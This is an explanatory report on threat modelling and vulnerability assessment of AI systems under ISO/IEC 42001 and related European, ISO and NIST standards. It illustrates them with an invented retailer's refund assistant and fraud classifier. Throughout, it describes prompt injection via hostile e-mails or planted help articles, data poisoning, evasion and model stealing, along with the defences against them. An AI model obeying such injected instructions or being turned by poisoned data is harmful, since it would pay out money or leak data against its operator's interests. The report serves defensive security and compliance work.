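# Threat modelling and vulnerability assessment of AI systems under ISO/IEC 42001

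## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require, and does it have a clause 13.1?

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing artificial intelligence (AI) within an organisation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to direct its work with AI. An organisation of any size that provides or uses AI products or services can adopt the standard, and must then assess and treat the risks of its AI. Threat modelling and vulnerability assessment can cover much of this work for security risks. Threat modelling analyses a system's design in a structured way to find what could go wrong and what to do about it. Vulnerability assessment examines and tests a system to find which weaknesses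 it actually has.

ISO/IEC 42001 has no clause 13.1, although people sometimes cite it as the source of a duty to carry out threat modelling. In the table of contents of ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), the last clause is 10.2, on nonconformity and corrective action, followed by Annexes A to D. The controls in Annex A stop at A.10.4, so there is no "A.13.1" either. It is unclear where the number comes from.

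No later edition has added a clause 13.1, and ISO's catalogue still lists the first edition as the published one. On 13 March 2026 CEN, the European standards committee, approved a European version that uses ISO's text "without any modification". Some national adoptions of the 2023 text carry a later year in catalogues, such as the Slovenian "ISO/IEC 42001:2025". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is also a national adoption and reproduces the standard "without deviations".

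Clauses 1 to 3 give the scope, references and definitions. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which cover context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Where a contract or checklist refers to 13.1, the relevant provisions are instead clauses 6.1.2 and 8.2 for risk assessment, control A.6.2.4 for testing and control A.6.2.6 for monitoring.

### The basic terms

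The example here is an invented retailer that runs a support assistant built on a language model hosted by an outside supplier. The assistant reads help articles and customer e-mails and can refund up to £200. The retailer also has its own fraud classifier, a smaller model that it retrains monthly on cases its staff have labelled.

An *asset* is anything worth protecting. Here, the assets are the customer data, the labelled cases, the classifier and the assistant's ability to pay out money. A *threat* is a way someone or something could cause harm to or through the system, such as a fraudster writing e-mails to obtain refunds. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets a threat succeed. For example, the assistant might tend to obey instructions that a customer has hidden in an e-mail. *Risk* combines how likely a threat is to succeed with the consequences if it does. A *control* is any measure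 that maintains or changes a risk. The £200 limit is a control even if the retailer introduced it for accounting reasons.

Clause 3 of the standard defines only two of these five terms, risk and control. It defines risk as "effect of uncertainty", which is wider than the definition security people use because the effect may be good or bad, but a note to the definition includes the familiar combination of consequences and likelihood. According to a note to the definition of control, controls may not always have the effect that people intend or assume, which is a good reason to test them.

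An analyst doing threat modelling can see from a diagram alone that text from strangers reaches a component of the retailer's assistant that can pay refunds. Finding out how often a hostile e-mail would succeed takes vulnerability assessment, in which a tester makes many attempts against a running system. The analyst may list weaknesses that the finished system does not have, while the tester will miss any that nobody thought to test for. It makes sense to do the threat modelling first and use it to decide what to test.

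The two also belong to different stages of a system's life. AWS describes the life cycle in ISO/IEC 22989, the companion standard on AI terminology, as running from inception through design and development, verification and validation, and deployment to operation, monitoring and re-evaluation. Threat modelling can start at design, but most vulnerability assessment has to wait until there is something to verify.

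All of this applies to ordinary software too, but a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data. Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program, so they can usually find and correct the line that causes a fault. Training a model adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs fit the examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rules, so a fault often has no line of code behind it. Output can also vary, because a language model usually chooses its words with some randomness. The same e-mail may get a correct answer one day and a wrong one the next, so a single passed test proves little. OWASP's *General controls*, part of a guide to AI security from a non-profit software security group, adds that models can go stale, that people find them hard to understand, and that manipulated data becomes a source of risk. It counts training data and model parameters among the new assets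 that need protection. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) gives AI's "distinct differences to software" as the reason for having a separate code.

### Risk criteria and risk assessment: clauses 6.1.1 and 6.1.2

Clause 6.1.1 requires an organisation to establish and maintain AI risk criteria. These must distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones and support the assessment of risks and impacts and the choice of treatment. The clause sets no scale or thresholds. Our retailer might record that it will tolerate a certain yearly loss to refund fraud but no disclosure of one customer's data to another. Another retailer could set different limits and still conform.

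The organisation must then determine its risks according to the AI system's domain, context and intended use, and the organisation's own circumstances. An organisation with many systems may do this for groups of them. The organisation must also plan how to act on the risks and how to check whether the actions worked, and keep records of what it did.

Clause 6.1.2 requires a risk assessment process that fits the organisation's AI policy and objectives and identifies the risks that help or hinder those objectives. For each risk, the organisation assesses the potential consequences for itself, individuals and societies, assesses the realistic likelihood "where applicable", and sets a level of risk. It then compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first.

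The organisation must also design the process so that repeated assessments can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". Clause 3 does not define these three adjectives. On an ordinary reading, they mean that two competent teams assessing the same system should reach similar results, that the results should reflect the actual risk, and that this year's results should be comparable with last year's.

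This is difficult for threat modelling, where the results depend a good deal on who takes part. To meet the requirement, a firm probably has to specify in writing beforehand how detailed the system diagram should be, which list of threats the team works through, what scales it uses, and which kinds of expert must take part. For tests of a model whose output varies, it would also need to record the model version and the number of attempts. Otherwise, a better result next year may only reflect fewer attempts.

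None of these requirements names a method, and the terms "threat modelling" and "vulnerability assessment" do not appear in clauses 4 to 10 or Annex A. The standard omits methods deliberately, at least in general. Its introduction disclaims "specific guidance on management processes" and lets organisations combine accepted frameworks, other international standards and their own experience. ISO's catalogue describes the standard as dealing with the management of AI risks across an organisation rather than the details of particular applications.

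Threat modelling is therefore one way to comply with part of clause 6.1.2. A firm could conform without it if another process gave the results the clause requires. In practice, it seems more likely that a firm would have an excellent threat model and still fall short, for example because it never wrote down its risk criteria or ignored losses to customers. Some risks to a firm's AI objectives also involve no attacker. If the retailer's fraud classifier wrongly flags customers from one neighbourhood more often than others, a security analysis may well miss it.

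Within those limits, the techniques fit the clause well. Threat modelling helps to identify risks and describes how each could unfold, which makes the consequences easier to estimate. Vulnerability assessment supplies evidence on likelihood, which is otherwise mostly guesswork.

### Impact assessment and repetition: clauses 6.1.4, 8.2 and 8.4

Clause 6.1.4 also requires an AI system impact assessment. The organisation must assess how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, taking account of the technical and social setting and the applicable jurisdictions. It must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment under 6.1.2.

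The words "foreseeable misuse" are important for security work because they bring deliberate abuse into the impact assessment, which might otherwise cover only the system working as planned. The assessment also covers harm to people outside the company, which companies tend to undercount. A fraudulent refund costs the retailer at most £200. If the classifier wrongly marks a customer as a fraudster, she may lose a refund she needed, and that loss never appears in the retailer's accounts. A note to the clause allows organisations to require separate impact assessments for security, safety or privacy where the setting calls for them.

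Clause 8.2, in both the original and the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, requires organisations to repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals, or when significant changes are proposed or occur, and to keep the results of every assessment. Clause 8.4 requires the same for impact assessments, though its wording mentions only proposed changes.

The difference matters for a firm that rents its model. If the supplier replaces the hosted model overnight, a change has occurred that the retailer never proposed, and clause 8.2 applies if the change is significant. It is sensible to redo both assessments together, since the results of one are used in the other. The organisation again decides what counts as "significant", and the retailer's definition has to deal with its monthly retraining. A full reassessment every month would be excessive for most firms, but exempting retraining altogether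 would miss the point at which bad data enters the classifier. A reasonable compromise would be to run a short, fixed set of checks after each retraining and do a full reassessment if any of them fails. Risk treatment, under clauses 6.1.3 and 8.3, comes afterwards.

### The security content of Annexes A and B

Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups, A.2 to A.10. The annex is "normative", meaning it is formally part of the standard, but organisations do not have to use every control in it. They work out which controls they need to address their risks, check that list against Annex A for omissions, and write a statement of applicability that lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. They may also design their own controls.

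Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control. Organisations must consider this guidance, but B.1 lets them extend it, modify it or replace it with their own approach. An auditor can expect a written reason for a missing control, but organisations need not justify in the statement of applicability which parts of the guidance they followed.

None of the 38 controls contains the word "security", and almost all of the annexes' material on the subject is in the guidance.

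| Control | What the organisation must do | What Annex B adds for security |
|---|---|---|
| A.4.2 Resource documentation | Identify and document the resources each life-cycle stage needs | Suggests data flow or architecture diagrams |
| A.6.2.3 Design documentation | Document design and development | Includes the security threats considered over the life cycle |
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Define test measures and criteria for using them | Covers test methods, test data and release criteria, with no mention of attacks |
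| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Provide at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support | Recommends identifying AI-specific security threats |
| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Decide when to keep logs, at the least while the system is in use | Suggests logging times of use, input data and abnormal outputs |
| A.7.2 Data for development | Define and run data management processes | Mentions threats that arise from dependence on data |

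Together, the rows on resources and design describe something close to a threat model, with a diagram of how data moves through the system and a record of the threats the designers considered. A firm that does threat modelling will produce both documents anyway.

Vulnerability assessment fits best under control A.6.2.4, although the guidance for that control covers reliability and safety more than attacks. It recommends documented evaluation criteria, such as acceptable error rates. If a system doesn't meet them, the organisation should reconsider its intended use or manage the deficiencies. A firm can add a criterion for resistance to attack. Under the guidance on operation, B.6.2.6, performance assessment can require the controlled introduction of erroneous or spurious data, which is similar to what a security tester does.

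B.6.2.6 also lists three AI-specific threats as examples: data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion. B.6.2.3 lists the same three. Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the model learns something wrong. Model stealing is copying a model, for instance by querying it many times and training an imitation on the answers. Model inversion is using a model to reconstruct information about its training data.

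The guidance presents these as examples, not a complete list, and an assessor should treat them that way. They omit evasion, which means crafting an input so that a trained model misjudges it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes evasion alongside poisoning and privacy breaches in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The examples also omit prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions in text it should treat only as data. The UK government lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart. These are probably the two most pressing attacks for the retailer. A claim could be worded so that the fraud classifier misses it, and an e-mail could contain instructions that make the assistant issue a refund.

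Besides A.7.2, the data controls require organisations to document how they acquired and selected their data (A.7.3), set and meet quality requirements for it (A.7.4), and record where it came from (A.7.5). These records would help an investigator trace a batch of suspect labels in the retailer's fraud cases. But the standard gives little guidance on deliberate tampering. OWASP's *Development-time threats* says B.7.2 only "briefly mentions" the security risks to data during development.

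A.10.3 covers suppliers and requires a process to ensure that the organisation's use of supplied services, products or materials fits its approach to responsible AI. Clause 8.1 also requires organisations to control outside services relevant to the management system. The retailer cannot inspect the training data of a model it rents, so for that part of the system it has to rely on contract terms, whatever the supplier discloses, and its own tests from the outside.

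NIST has also published a crosswalk, a table that matches its AI risk management framework to ISO/IEC 42001. For the item on evaluating and documenting security and resilience, it lists seven parts of Annex B, including B.6.2.3 on design documentation, B.7.2 on data and B.5.2 on impact assessment. It omits B.6.2.4, which has guidance on testing, and B.6.2.6, which has guidance on threats in operation. Both appear under other items, such as the one on regular evaluation for safety risks, so a firm that looked up only the security item would miss them. NIST worked from the final draft of the standard rather than the published text.

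## Which other standards say what the analysis must contain?

Clause 6.1.2 requires an organisation to identify and assess its AI risks but lets it choose the method. Six other documents help with the method. ISO/IEC 27090 and ISO/IEC 23894 offer guidance. ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard developed from the UK's voluntary code, contains requirements. prEN 18282 is still a draft, but it is the most closely connected to a law. The US institute NIST is also working on a voluntary profile for AI security.

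None of the six standards binds a firm by itself. A standard's requirements apply only to those who say they follow it, unless a law or contract makes them mandatory.

### ISO/IEC 27090: a catalogue of attacks

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026. According to its official scope, it gives organisations information about the consequences of AI-specific security threats throughout a system's life, and how to detect and mitigate them (ISO/IEC, 2026). It applies to organisations of any size that develop or use AI. It is guidance, so a firm can choose how much of it to use.

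ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary from the firm IsecT, describes the structure of the standard of the same name. Clause 5 covers applying information security to AI, clause 6 the ways an attacker can compromise an AI system, and clause 7 mitigations and how they interact with the threats and each other. Annex A maps attacks to life-cycle stages and assets. Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks, and Annex C covers federated learning, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data.

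The standard describes at least a dozen threats, with about a page on each explaining the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. The threats include data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion. They also include evasion and prompt injection, which ISO/IEC 42001's own guidance omits. Others are membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data) and output injection, in which a model's output carries an attack into whatever program reads it next.

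Annex A is probably the most useful part for threat modelling. The retailer could start from an asset, such as its labelled fraud cases, and look up which attacks affect it and at what stage. A page per threat is enough to ensure that somebody asks whether the threat applies, but a tester would need much more detail to design a test.

ISO27001security's main criticism is that the standard deals almost entirely with deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely omits insider threats and accidents, such as design flaws, bugs and power problems. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a blog post written before the standard was published, adds that the text underrepresents harm to anyone other than the organisation that owns the system. A change in the scope is consistent with the focus on attacks, as the 2025 draft from ISO/IEC (2025) covered "security threats and failures"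 and the published version covers "security threats and compromises".

ISO/IEC 27090 is a cybersecurity standard, so its focus on attackers is unsurprising. The point about insiders is only partly right, because the standard's advice on data poisoning also applies to a dishonest employee who mislabels fraud cases. But an honest employee who misunderstands the labelling rules can do the same damage, and a list of attacks gives the assessor no reason to check for that. The neglect of losses to people outside the organisation matters more here, because clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess consequences for individuals and societies. A firm that worked only from ISO/IEC 27090 would probably not satisfy that clause.

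The commentary also objects to the emphasis on detection, which could suggest that controls do nothing against attacks nobody notices. But the retailer's £200 limit caps each refund whether or not anyone notices the fraud.

Work on the standard began in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Because the field has changed quickly over the four years of drafting, the standard's list of threats is best treated as a minimum.

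### The UK Code and ETSI EN 304 223

The UK government published its voluntary Code of Practice on 31 January 2025, and planned from the start to base a global standard on it. It took the text to ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology. ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025, consulted the national standards bodies from September to December, and adopted the result as a European standard on 8 December 2025. The national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standard.

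ETSI EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has 13 principles across five phases, from secure design to secure end of life. As in the Code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Principle 3 concerns threats and risks. The standard keeps the wording of the Code's provision 3.1 and its sub-provisions but renumbers them.

| UK Code | ETSI EN 304 223 | Who must act | Verb | What the provision asks for |
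|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, first sentence | 5.1.3-1 | Both developers and system operators | Shall | Work out what threatens their systems and deal with the resulting security risks |
| 3.1, second sentence | 5.1.3-1 | Not stated | Should | Review and update the threat modelling regularly, and address AI-specific attacks |
| 3.1.1 | 5.1.3-1.1 | Not stated | Shall | Carry out threat modelling and risk management for risks that arise when a setting or configuration option is new or changes |
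| 3.1.2 | 5.1.3-1.2 | Developers | Shall | Manage the risks of functions the system does not need |
| 3.1.3 | 5.1.3-1.3 | System operators | Shall | Apply controls to the risks found, considering cost and the firm's risk tolerance |

Provision 3.1 requires firms to analyse threats, but only recommends that they cover AI-specific attacks and review the analysis regularly. On its own, it would let a firm conform by doing a general threat analysis that left out data poisoning. Other provisions close most of that gap. Before creating an AI system, a firm "shall" assess and document the associated AI security risks (5.1.2-1), and it "shall" design the system to withstand adversarial attacks (5.1.2-2). A firm could hardly do either without considering attacks specific to AI.

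Provision 3.1 lists data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples of such attacks, all of which concern training data. It omits prompt injection, although the document's introduction mentions it. A retailer that copied the three examples into its template would miss prompt injection through a hostile e-mail, which may well be its most likely attack.

ETSI's provision 3.1.1 is stricter about when to repeat the work than clause 8.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, which lets the organisation decide which changes are significant. ETSI requires a repeat whenever a new or updated setting creates security risks, at any stage of the life cycle. If the retailer raised its refund limit from £200 to £300, it might reasonably call the change minor under clause 8.2, but under ETSI it would have to revisit the threat model. The ETSI glossary defines threat modelling more narrowly, as something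 done during "design and development phases", but a firm should follow the provision because it is the requirement.

It is less clear whether monthly retraining on new labels counts as changing a setting. ETSI separately requires firms to repeat their checks on data and inputs when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning (5.2.1-4.1). It also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again (5.4.1-2). Together, these provisions support the short monthly checks suggested earlier for the fraud classifier.

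Provision 3.1.2 covers functions the system doesn't need, such as a model's ability to handle several kinds of input when the system uses only one. If the retailer's hosted model can read images but the assistant needs only text, image input gives attackers an extra way in. Switching it off removes that route without any testing.

The duties depend on a firm's role. A developer creates or adapts a model or system, a system operator deploys or maintains one, and the same firm can be both. The retailer is both for its fraud classifier. For the assistant, it is a system operator and probably also a developer, because it built a system around the rented model and connected it to refunds.

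Several provisions outside principle 3 supply material that a threat model needs:

- an inventory of assets that includes how they depend on each other (5.2.1-1)
- a security risk assessment of any external component (5.1.2-4)
- a risk assessment of the permissions the AI system has on other systems, which must go no further than its function requires (5.1.2-6)

All of these are "shall" provisions. So is security testing before release, although the use of independent testers is a "should".

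ETSI does not prescribe a threat modelling procedure. For principle 3, it refers readers to other works, including OWASP's AI Exchange, NIST's taxonomy of attacks and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. ETSI has also published an implementation guide, TR 104 128. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), the guide's cases include a company's customer chatbot and a machine-learning fraud detector, which are also the retailer's two systems. TS 104 216 explains how to evaluate a system against the standard.

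### The EU AI Act and the draft prEN 18282

Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions used to secure them must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, these solutions must include measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), inputs designed to make the model err, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

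These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by amending the Act in July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

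The retailer's systems would probably not count as high-risk even if the retailer sold in the EU. Customer support is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A similar classifier could count as high-risk if a lender used it to decide who gets credit.

*Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18282 from CEN and its electrical standards counterpart CENELEC, aims to help firms meet Article 15(5). It is meant for high-risk systems but can be used for others. Its results feed into the provider's overall risk management process rather than a separate one. A companion draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers that process. A firm with a process under clause 6.1.2 could use prEN 18282 in much the same way.

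Of the six documents, prEN 18282 comes closest to an ordered procedure. Clause 5 sets the framework, and the steps follow in clauses 6 to 12:

1. **Circumstances (clause 6).** The firm records the system's scope and operational context, its assets and its operating conditions. For the retailer's assistant, this would include the fact that strangers can send it text. Annex D, which is a formal part of the draft, covers AI-specific assets.
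2. **Vulnerabilities (clause 7).** The firm identifies weaknesses specific to AI, such as a model's tendency to obey instructions in an e-mail.
3. **Threats (clause 8).** It identifies who or what could exploit those weaknesses. Clauses 7 and 8 each have a subclause that links their results to one another and to the measures.
4. **Relevant risks (clause 9).** It decides which risks matter for this system and which it can accept, and connects them to the system's risk controls.
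5. **Measures (clause 10).** For each of the five problems in Article 15(5), the draft has subclauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it.
6. **Documentation (clause 12).** The firm documents each of the earlier steps, along with its testing, which clause 11 covers, and the instructions for use.

The main benefit of this order is that a reviewer can trace any measure back to the weakness and circumstances that made it necessary. The reviewer can also spot a threat with no measure against it. That would help produce the "consistent, valid and comparable results" that clause 6.1.2 requires. The draft puts vulnerabilities before threats, whereas many analysts start with the attacker. Because the clauses are linked, the order matters less, provided the firm keeps revising the two lists until they agree.

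Clause 10 of the draft has about eleven pages on measures for the five problems named in the Act, but only about one on measures for threats to generative models, including language models. This is probably because Article 15(5) of the Act does not mention prompt injection by name. The draft does define both direct prompt injection, where the attacker types instructions to the system, and indirect prompt injection, where the attacker plants them in material that the system will read later.

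Some of its other definitions need care. It uses "control" for measures that limit or contain the consequences of an attack over time, which is much narrower than the meaning in ISO/IEC 42001. Its definition of data poisoning, adapted from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, includes data that a model retrieves while in use. Someone who planted instructions in one of the retailer's help articles would therefore be carrying out both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. A firm should choose one set of definitions and write it down, because two teams could otherwise easily file the same attack under different headings, which would make next year's results hard to compare with this year's.

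Like ISO/IEC 27090, the draft concentrates on attackers. It defines cybersecurity for AI systems in terms of "malicious third parties", which may not include employees. It is somewhat wider in that it also covers model flaws, which, according to a note, exist independently of any external attack. The draft also states that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation.

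#### How far the draft has got

CEN and CENELEC sent prEN 18282 to enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote, on 7 May 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) set a deadline of 15 July for public comments in Germany. A Luxembourg government list on Portail Qualité shows prEN 18282 as still under development and a related standard on quality management, EN 18286, as already published. The catalogue entry for the CEN and CENELEC draft gives a publication date of 12 January 2027.

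The text of prEN 18282 may change little before then. To speed up work for the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC (2025) allowed drafts to skip the final formal vote if the enquiry goes well, with comments held over for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes that route, firms may have to use a first edition with some known faults.

Publication alone would give prEN 18282 no special legal status. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first checks whether a standard accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission has the reference listed in the EU's Official Journal. The standard then carries a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume a provider who follows it has met the legal requirements it covers. EN 18286 has been through this process. Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its start as a harmonised standard to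 14 October. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would become a harmonised standard in about April 2027, well before the December deadline. Until then, a firm can draw ideas from the draft but should not cite it as proof of compliance.

### ISO/IEC 23894 and the work at NIST

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risk in general. It adapts ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, to organisations that develop or use AI. Its annexes list common objectives and sources of risk, including data problems, hardware faults and immature technology. It has much less detail on attacks than ISO/IEC 27090 but covers the accidents that ISO/IEC 27090 leaves out, so the two complement each other well.

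NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. A profile selects the parts of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework that matter most for a particular use. This one covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The last is easy to leave out of a threat model, but a fraudster with a language model can write a thousand different refund claims in an afternoon. The profile is voluntary. ETSI has mapped the requirements of EN 304 223 to it, which should save some work for a firm that must satisfy both European and American customers.

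### What each document adds to clause 6.1.2

A firm does not need all six. The retailer could sensibly use ETSI EN 304 223 for the duties, ISO/IEC 27090 for the list of attacks and ISO/IEC 23894 for risks that involve no attacker. It could also follow the order of steps in prEN 18282. It would still have to write its own risk criteria and assess the consequences for its customers.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Force | What it adds to clause 6.1.2 |
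|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published October 2026 | Guidance | At least a dozen attacks to check for, with consequences, detection and mitigation |
| UK Code of Practice | Published January 2025 | Voluntary code with "shall" and "should" provisions | An explicit call for threat modelling, and for repeating it when settings change |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard since December 2025 | Requirements for those who adopt it | The same provisions in a formal standard, with guides to implementation and evaluation |
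| prEN 18282 | Draft, with publication planned for January 2027 | None yet; may later support a presumption of conformity with the AI Act | An ordered path from circumstances to documented measures |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Published 2023 | Guidance | A general risk process and sources of risk that involve no attacker |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft issued December 2025 | Voluntary | Priorities within a general security framework, including attackers who use AI |

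## How are threat modelling methods adapted to machine-learning systems?

ETSI EN 304 223 requires firms to carry out threat modelling but does not specify a method. Most methods for AI start from the procedure that security engineers use for ordinary software. *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure in four steps: determine the scope, find the threats, choose countermeasures, and check that nothing important is missing. The first step also includes listing the assets, drawing the data flows and marking the trust boundaries. That makes seven tasks in all, and machine learning changes most of them.

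### The standard procedure

Setting the scope means deciding which components, people and suppliers to include. If a firm rents a language model, the model belongs in the analysis as an external entity because the firm acts on its answers, even though the firm cannot inspect its internals.

The next step is to list the assets, which Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends doing before thinking about attacks. Its list goes beyond databases and passwords to include the integrity of prompts and of any actions the system takes, as well as users' trust in the answers. It also recommends deciding early what the system must never do. For example, the retailer might write down that the assistant must never send a refund to an account other than the one that paid.

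The analyst then draws a data-flow diagram. Rectangles stand for outside parties such as customers, circles for processes, pairs of parallel lines for data stores, and arrows for data flows. If the diagram gets crowded, the analyst can show a process in more detail in a separate diagram. The analyst also notes entry points, where someone can put data in, and exit points, where data can get out. In an AI system, the model's answers are an exit point, which people easily overlook because the system is meant to produce them.

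Dashed lines mark the trust boundaries, where data or commands pass between parts of the system that the firm trusts to different degrees. Analysts examine these boundaries most closely because somebody with few rights on one side may be able to influence something with more rights on the other.

Many analysts use STRIDE to find threats. It is a list of six threat categories that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft in 1999. Each category corresponds to the loss of a property that a secure system should have. By convention, analysts check each category only against the kinds of element it can affect.

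| Category | What goes wrong | Property lost | Elements to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone acts under a false identity | Authenticity | Outside parties, processes |
| Tampering | Someone alters data, code or a message | Integrity | Processes, stores, flows |
| Repudiation | Someone can plausibly deny what they did | Accountability | Outside parties, processes, stores that hold logs |
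| Information disclosure | Someone reads what they should not | Confidentiality | Processes, stores, flows |
| Denial of service | Legitimate users cannot use the system | Availability | Processes, stores, flows |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights they should not have | Authorisation | Processes |

The analyst goes through the diagram one element at a time. For the retailer's store of help articles, the analyst asks who could alter an article, who could read one they should not see, and who could make the store unavailable. Most of the answers are uninteresting, but the routine makes the team examine parts of the system that nobody had thought of as targets.

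For each credible threat, the team decides whether to remove the feature, add a control, share the risk with someone else or accept it. Finally, the team checks that every threat has a response, compares its list of threats with a published catalogue, and compares the diagram with the running system. Microsoft warns against relying on the simplified version in the design documents.

### What machine learning changes

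A conventional threat-modelling diagram shows a system in operation, but for a machine-learning system it also has to show where the model came from. Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, follow data through collection, preparation, training, prediction and retraining, and report that attackers can target every phase. The diagram should therefore include whoever supplies the data, whoever labels it, the training job, the store that holds finished models, and any route by which a model's results are reused as training data. For a language model, it should also include retrieval, the step that looks up documents and adds them to the prompt.

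*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) lists questions to ask at each stage. For data collection, the questions are whether the sources are trustworthy and whether anyone checked the data for tampering. For training, they are whether the environment was isolated and whether authorised staff did the labelling. Once the model is in use, they cover how it gets its input, whether anything validates its output, and whether the logs would allow someone to review a disputed decision. The labelling question is probably the easiest to forget, because in a firm like the retailer the fraud team labels the cases and may not know that its decisions become training data.

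Training data also brings a delay that an ordinary diagram does not show. A malicious request to a web server usually takes effect at once, but altered training data has no effect until the next training run, which may be months away, and it can go on affecting every later version of the model. By the time anything looks wrong, the firm may have deleted the logs that would explain it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites real attacks on Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, all of which relied on the model continuing to learn after release. A simple remedy is to label each arrow into the training job with how often data crosses, how long it stays in use and who can remove it. The firm can then keep its logs for at least as long as the data stays in use.

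Feedback loops need similar care. In the retailer's case, the fraud classifier flags suspicious claims, staff examine and label them, and the labels train the next version. Nobody examines the claims the classifier lets through. If it misses a type of fraud, that type may never enter the training data, and the next version will probably miss it too. This can happen without an attacker, though one who found the gap could exploit it for a long time. Drawing the loop makes it obvious, and the retailer could break it by having staff label a random sample of the claims that passed.

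#### Why no boundary runs through a prompt

Vassilev and colleagues explain that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so an attacker who controls some of the data can insert instructions. They compare this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data.

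An analyst could draw a trust boundary on the diagram between the retailer's instructions and the customer's e-mail, but nothing would enforce it, because the model processes both as one text. Microsoft recommends marking untrusted text and keeping it apart from instructions. This may well make attacks less successful, but a threat model should count it as a control that sometimes fails rather than as a boundary.

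The boundaries a firm can enforce are on either side of the model. Before the model, the firm can control what enters the prompt, so Microsoft treats prompt assembly as a security boundary in its own right. After the model, ordinary software can check which actions the model's output may trigger. Vassilev and colleagues mention designing applications on the assumption that the model is untrusted. A workable rule is to trust the model's output no more than the least trusted text in its input. Under that rule, once the retailer's assistant has read a stranger's e-mail, the refund service should treat any request from the assistant as if the stranger had written it.

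The diagram should also show what the model can do. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends documenting tool permissions along with data flows and trust boundaries. For the retailer, this means noting on the arrow to the refund service that the assistant can request refunds of up to £200.

#### How well STRIDE fits

STRIDE works for AI only if analysts know what to look for. Adam Shostack, a former Microsoft engineer who writes on threat modelling, commented on the blog Shostack + Friends that he would not generally expect a STRIDE analysis to uncover perturbation attacks, a form of evasion that relies on small changes to an input, unless the analysts had special training. Microsoft seems to have seen a similar need, since *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) supplements the company's existing practice with threats specific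 to machine learning.

The categories also overlap. Ditz and colleagues discuss prompt injection under tampering, because it changes how a system behaves, and again under repudiation, because an attacker can use it to carry out forbidden operations and perhaps hide them. It doesn't matter much which heading a threat is listed under, as long as it is listed, but the firm should choose a convention and write it down, as it should with its definitions of attacks.

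STRIDE is also limited by its focus on attackers. Microsoft advises teams to consider accidents as well, such as staff accepting a wrong answer because it sounds confident. It also advises them to consider the range of outputs that one input might produce.

### Describing the attacker

Whether a threat is realistic depends on who would carry it out. Analysts who model threats to machine-learning systems usually describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability.

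Breier and colleagues trace the first ideas on threat modelling for machine learning to Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*. The 2006 paper uses a program that detects intrusions into computer networks as its example, and classifies attacks along three dimensions:

- **Influence.** A causative attack changes the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for weaknesses in the finished model.
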